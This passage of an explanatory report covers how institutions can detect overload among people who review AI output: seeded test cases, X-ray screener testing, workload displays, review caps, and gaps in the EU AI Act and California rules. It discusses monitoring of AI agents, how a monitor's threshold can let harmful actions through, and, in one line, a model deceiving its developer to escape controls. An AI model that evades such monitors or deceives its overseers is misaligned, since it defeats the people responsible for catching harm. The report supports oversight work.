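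To test the monitor as well as the reviewers, the developer has to plant harmful-looking test actions among the agents' own before the monitor scores them. The developer also has to make sure the planted actions can't do damage if nobody stops them. If someone has raised the monitor's threshold so far that it misses 40% of harmful actions, about 40% of the planted ones will never reach a reviewer.

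### Why easy test cases mislead

A screener who recognises that an image is fake can pass the test without showing that she would find a real weapon. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 fake images from their own airport. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag.

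If 20 of 60 seeded cases are so obvious that even a rushed reviewer catches them, only the other 40 test whether she catches difficult errors. A perfect score then rules out a miss rate above about 7.5% on difficult errors, instead of the 5% it would rule out if all 60 were difficult. If all 60 are obvious, reviewers can keep scoring 100% even as they become more overloaded. A low score on easy cases is much more informative than a high one. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is alarming because the danger was clear.

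Test cases can also become easier with repetition. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' average score rose over four years, but the data can't show whether they had become more skilled or had seen the images before. The researchers recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average approaches 90%.

Staff may also find out that a test is happening. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes covert tests that the Transportation Security Administration ran on airport screeners. When the agency hired a contractor to repeat its local tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had for the local testers. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. One small airport had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after the agency shared the results with local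 managers.

The agency had also lost some of its data on fake X-ray threats. The software didn't work with some new X-ray machines that were meant to improve screening, so the agency switched the fake images off on those machines for an extended period and lost a check on how well the screeners were doing. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports reported no results at all.

### Working without the AI

Seeded cases show only how well people work with the software. To learn how they would manage without it, an institution needs to schedule periods of unassisted work. These can reveal a loss of skill, as in the Polish colonoscopy study, and may help prevent it.

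Periods without AI can harm patients. In the trials the Polish researchers cited, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the gain is the same at a clinic that does 500 examinations without AI, it will miss growths in about 40 patients in whom it would otherwise have found one. A smaller sample would harm fewer people but might not reveal anything. The margin of error around a 28% detection rate is about four points either way with 500 examinations, but about 12 with 50, which is twice the fall seen in Poland.

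In some kinds of work, a reviewer could judge a sample of cases before seeing the AI's answer, then look at it before making her decision final. Her manager would learn how well she does alone, and the patient or customer would still benefit from both opinions. This would take more of her time, and she may concentrate less if she knows the AI's answer is coming.

Having staff work without automation can also show how much they depend on it. In the invented clinic that filled its saved time with four more visits per clinician, an outage would leave each clinician 96 minutes short. The manager could find this out by turning off the scribe for one clinician for one day and postponing four of her routine visits, which would be much less disruptive than an outage affecting all ten clinicians.

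### Showing how much the automation is doing

The manager of the hypothetical benefits office could have seen her slack disappearing if a display had shown what percentage of its capacity the software was using. Software often logs such figures already, so displaying them takes little extra work.

Retries and human interventions are also worth tracking. A result may look the same whether an agent succeeded on its first attempt or its fifth, so a rise in retries can reveal a problem before the results get worse.

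Some software has no practical maximum, so stating its workload as a percentage of capacity means little. The manager can instead convert its output into staff time. Each clerk decides 10 claims a day, so software that decides 18 does the work of 1.8 clerks. The office would need that much extra staffing if the software stopped.

The best evidence for these displays comes from aviation. When a gauge showed an engine failure, pilots in the Delft simulator noticed it equally quickly with and without the autopilot. But the crew of the aircraft that crashed in Brazil got repeated alerts about its falling performance and did not carry out the procedures for them. An office should therefore decide in advance what it will do when the number gets too high. It might require the manager to hire someone or explain why not whenever the software has done more than one clerk's work for a month.

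### Counting everyone who asked for help

On the Social Security and tax lines, people could drop out of a measure when they hung up, accepted a callback or reached a machine. An agency can prevent this by assigning every caller to exactly one category: helped by staff, helped by automation, gave up, turned away or still waiting. The category counts have to add up to the total number of callers. Moving people between categories can still make the service look better than it is, but it can't remove them from the total.

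The category most open to abuse is "helped by automation", because it might include callers who hung up on a voicebot. The agency could check by phoning a random sample of these callers the next day. It would also need to link repeated calls from the same person, which means keeping more information about callers. The tax service's planned customer response rate would need the same kinds of checks.

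AI developers need a similar total for their agents' actions, including those that the monitor let through. The developer with 200 flags a day would then notice that it was flagging a much smaller share of the actions. The count of defects that Chan and colleagues propose also needs a total, because 50 defects in 1,000 pieces of work are much worse than 50 in 10,000.

### Keeping reports away from appraisals

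These counts leave out what a nurse notices about a struggling ward. She is more likely to report it if the person who receives the report has no say over her pay, shifts or promotion. NASA runs a system like this for the FAA in American aviation. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The FAA does not use the reports against the people who sent them, with exceptions such as crimes and accidents.

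Air traffic controllers confidentially reported many events that were missing from the FAA's main database of errors. Edmondson's small study of hospital units suggests that people reveal more mistakes when they don't expect punishment.

Confidential reports are harder to investigate, and on a ward with six nurses the details may identify the writer anyway. Confidentiality also doesn't help a nurse who has no time to write a report, so the form has to be short. Someone outside the ward needs time to read the reports. As with other incident reports, the number received is a poor measure of risk.

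### Limiting how much enters review

Reviewers can clear almost any queue if they hurry enough. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes a way to protect them from that pressure in places such as patent offices and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes it cheap to do so. Proper review is possible only if:

number of submissions × time needed to review each one ≤ reviewers' available time

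Beyond that point, either some submissions get no review or reviewers spend less time on each one. Naito cites research on American patent examiners who had less time for each application after being promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewing time delays it by 2.6 years. Naito therefore suggests a cap, such as 100 hours of review a week. Reviewers would take submissions in order, give each the time it needs and leave the rest for the following week. The institution would still be overloaded, but the overload would show up as a growing queue instead of a hidden decline in quality.

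The same cap would let the hypothetical developer see that its reviewers are falling behind when its agents do five times as much work. Its monitor flags 1,000 actions a day, and the five reviewers can properly check 200. That leaves 800 flags unchecked at the end of the first day and 1,600 at the end of the second. The developer would also have to keep the monitor's threshold fixed, or an engineer could clear the backlog by changing it to flag fewer actions.

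An institution also has to stop its queue from growing forever. A developer can run fewer agents, but a patent office doesn't control how many people apply. Naito would limit how much each verified person can submit and how complex each submission can be, based on features that software can count, such as pages and references. People could exceed these limits by waiting under supervision, for example for 16 hours if a submission scores eight times the threshold. Naito uses waiting to show that a system could work without judging content or selling access, but does not recommend it as it stands because it would be especially hard on disabled people and people who live far away.

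In Naito's simulations, combining submission limits with the complexity score delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. Naito assumed the ranges for growth and the score's effect, so the result is not evidence that the scheme works. The advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might do so in one or two.

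The preprint server arXiv has adopted a simpler limit. As Naito notes, in 2026 it began allowing each person only two submissions a month. But a limit per person can't control the total if enough new people submit.

A cap on review also suits only work that can wait. A hospital can't hold a patient's two o'clock check until next week.

### More work, gaming and blame

Overloaded staff may reasonably object that they don't have time for more measurement. The seeded cases in the developer's queue would take only 2% of reviewing time, but preparing realistic ones also takes time. A new form would be a worse choice for a ward where nurses already skip the existing one. It makes sense to start with records that software can produce automatically, and to stop collecting figures that nobody uses.

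People can also game the measures. The airport system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded which fake threats screeners caught but had no usable figures for false alarms. A screener who reported every bag as suspicious would get a perfect score, although the delays would soon reveal what she was doing. A reviewer of AI agents could do the same by rejecting everything. Including harmless test cases would expose this. Having outsiders choose the cases makes it harder for managers to pick easy ones. Outside testers aren't always stricter, though. GAO reports that pass rates in a different test of American screeners dipped in 2010, when the agency's own staff took over from a contractor and scored less flexibly.

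The objection about blame is more serious. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. Scores differ partly by luck, because one screener may have had harder images than another. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual. In the last half-year they studied, reaching 0.8 took 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

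An institution that wants to detect overload can avoid much of this problem by combining scores from many people and comparing busy periods with quiet ones. If nearly everyone misses more when the queue is long, disciplining individuals won't help. An employer shouldn't ignore a screener who keeps missing bombs, but it should give her enough test cases to be sure and offer training before disciplining her. If staff learn that honest results lead to punishment, scores may improve but become less useful for detecting overload.

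### What the rules require

A rule that requires a person to check an AI's work doesn't guarantee that the person has time to do it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 82 exam answers graded by an AI system and told them that university regulations required a human check. The groups had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The study was about software design, not the effects of workload, but the exercise shows how easily an institution could give a reviewer too little time.

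The main rules and guidance on AI oversight leave the same gap:

| | Status | Oversight and reporting | Measure of reviewers' workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to monitor, override and stop the system; providers must report serious incidents | None |
| California's frontier AI law | Took effect in January 2026 | Developers must report critical safety incidents; large ones must publish a safety framework | None |
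| Joint Commission guidance for hospitals | Voluntary; published in September 2025 | Hospitals should monitor AI tools and report safety events confidentially | None |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law dated 8 July, postponed the EU dates set in the original act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the first date covers a list of high-risk uses and the second covers AI in regulated products. The list includes systems that decide who gets public benefits, and many medical devices fall under the second date.

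Under Article 14 of the act, in the 2024 text, human overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, but the article sets no minimum and doesn't require anyone to measure it. Naito makes the general point that such rules specify what reviewers must do but not how their capacity will keep up with the volume of work.

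The act's incident reports won't cover reviewers' workload. The 2024 text defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report it, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. These reports can help prevent a repeat, but they come after the harm and leave out most near misses. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but that doesn't cover workload either.

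California's law, signed in September 2025, also gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it defines involve actual harm, but it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Large developers must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns. A reviewer could use this channel to warn that nobody has time to read the flags, if her job is covered and she considers the shortage a serious enough danger.

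The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, wrote guidance that encourages hospitals to keep checking AI tools after they start using them. A hospital could follow this advice by tracking a tool's accuracy but not how many of its alerts each nurse has to answer.

Gaube and colleagues include the time available for review in their framework for human oversight. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. To address this, a rule could require organisations to record how many cases each reviewer receives, how long she spends on them and how many deliberately planted errors she catches.

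Regulators have limited reviewers' work before. EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that time. The rules also don't limit how many bags a screener sees in those 20 minutes. There is still time to set better limits for high-risk AI, because by October 2026 European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards that support the EU AI Act, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
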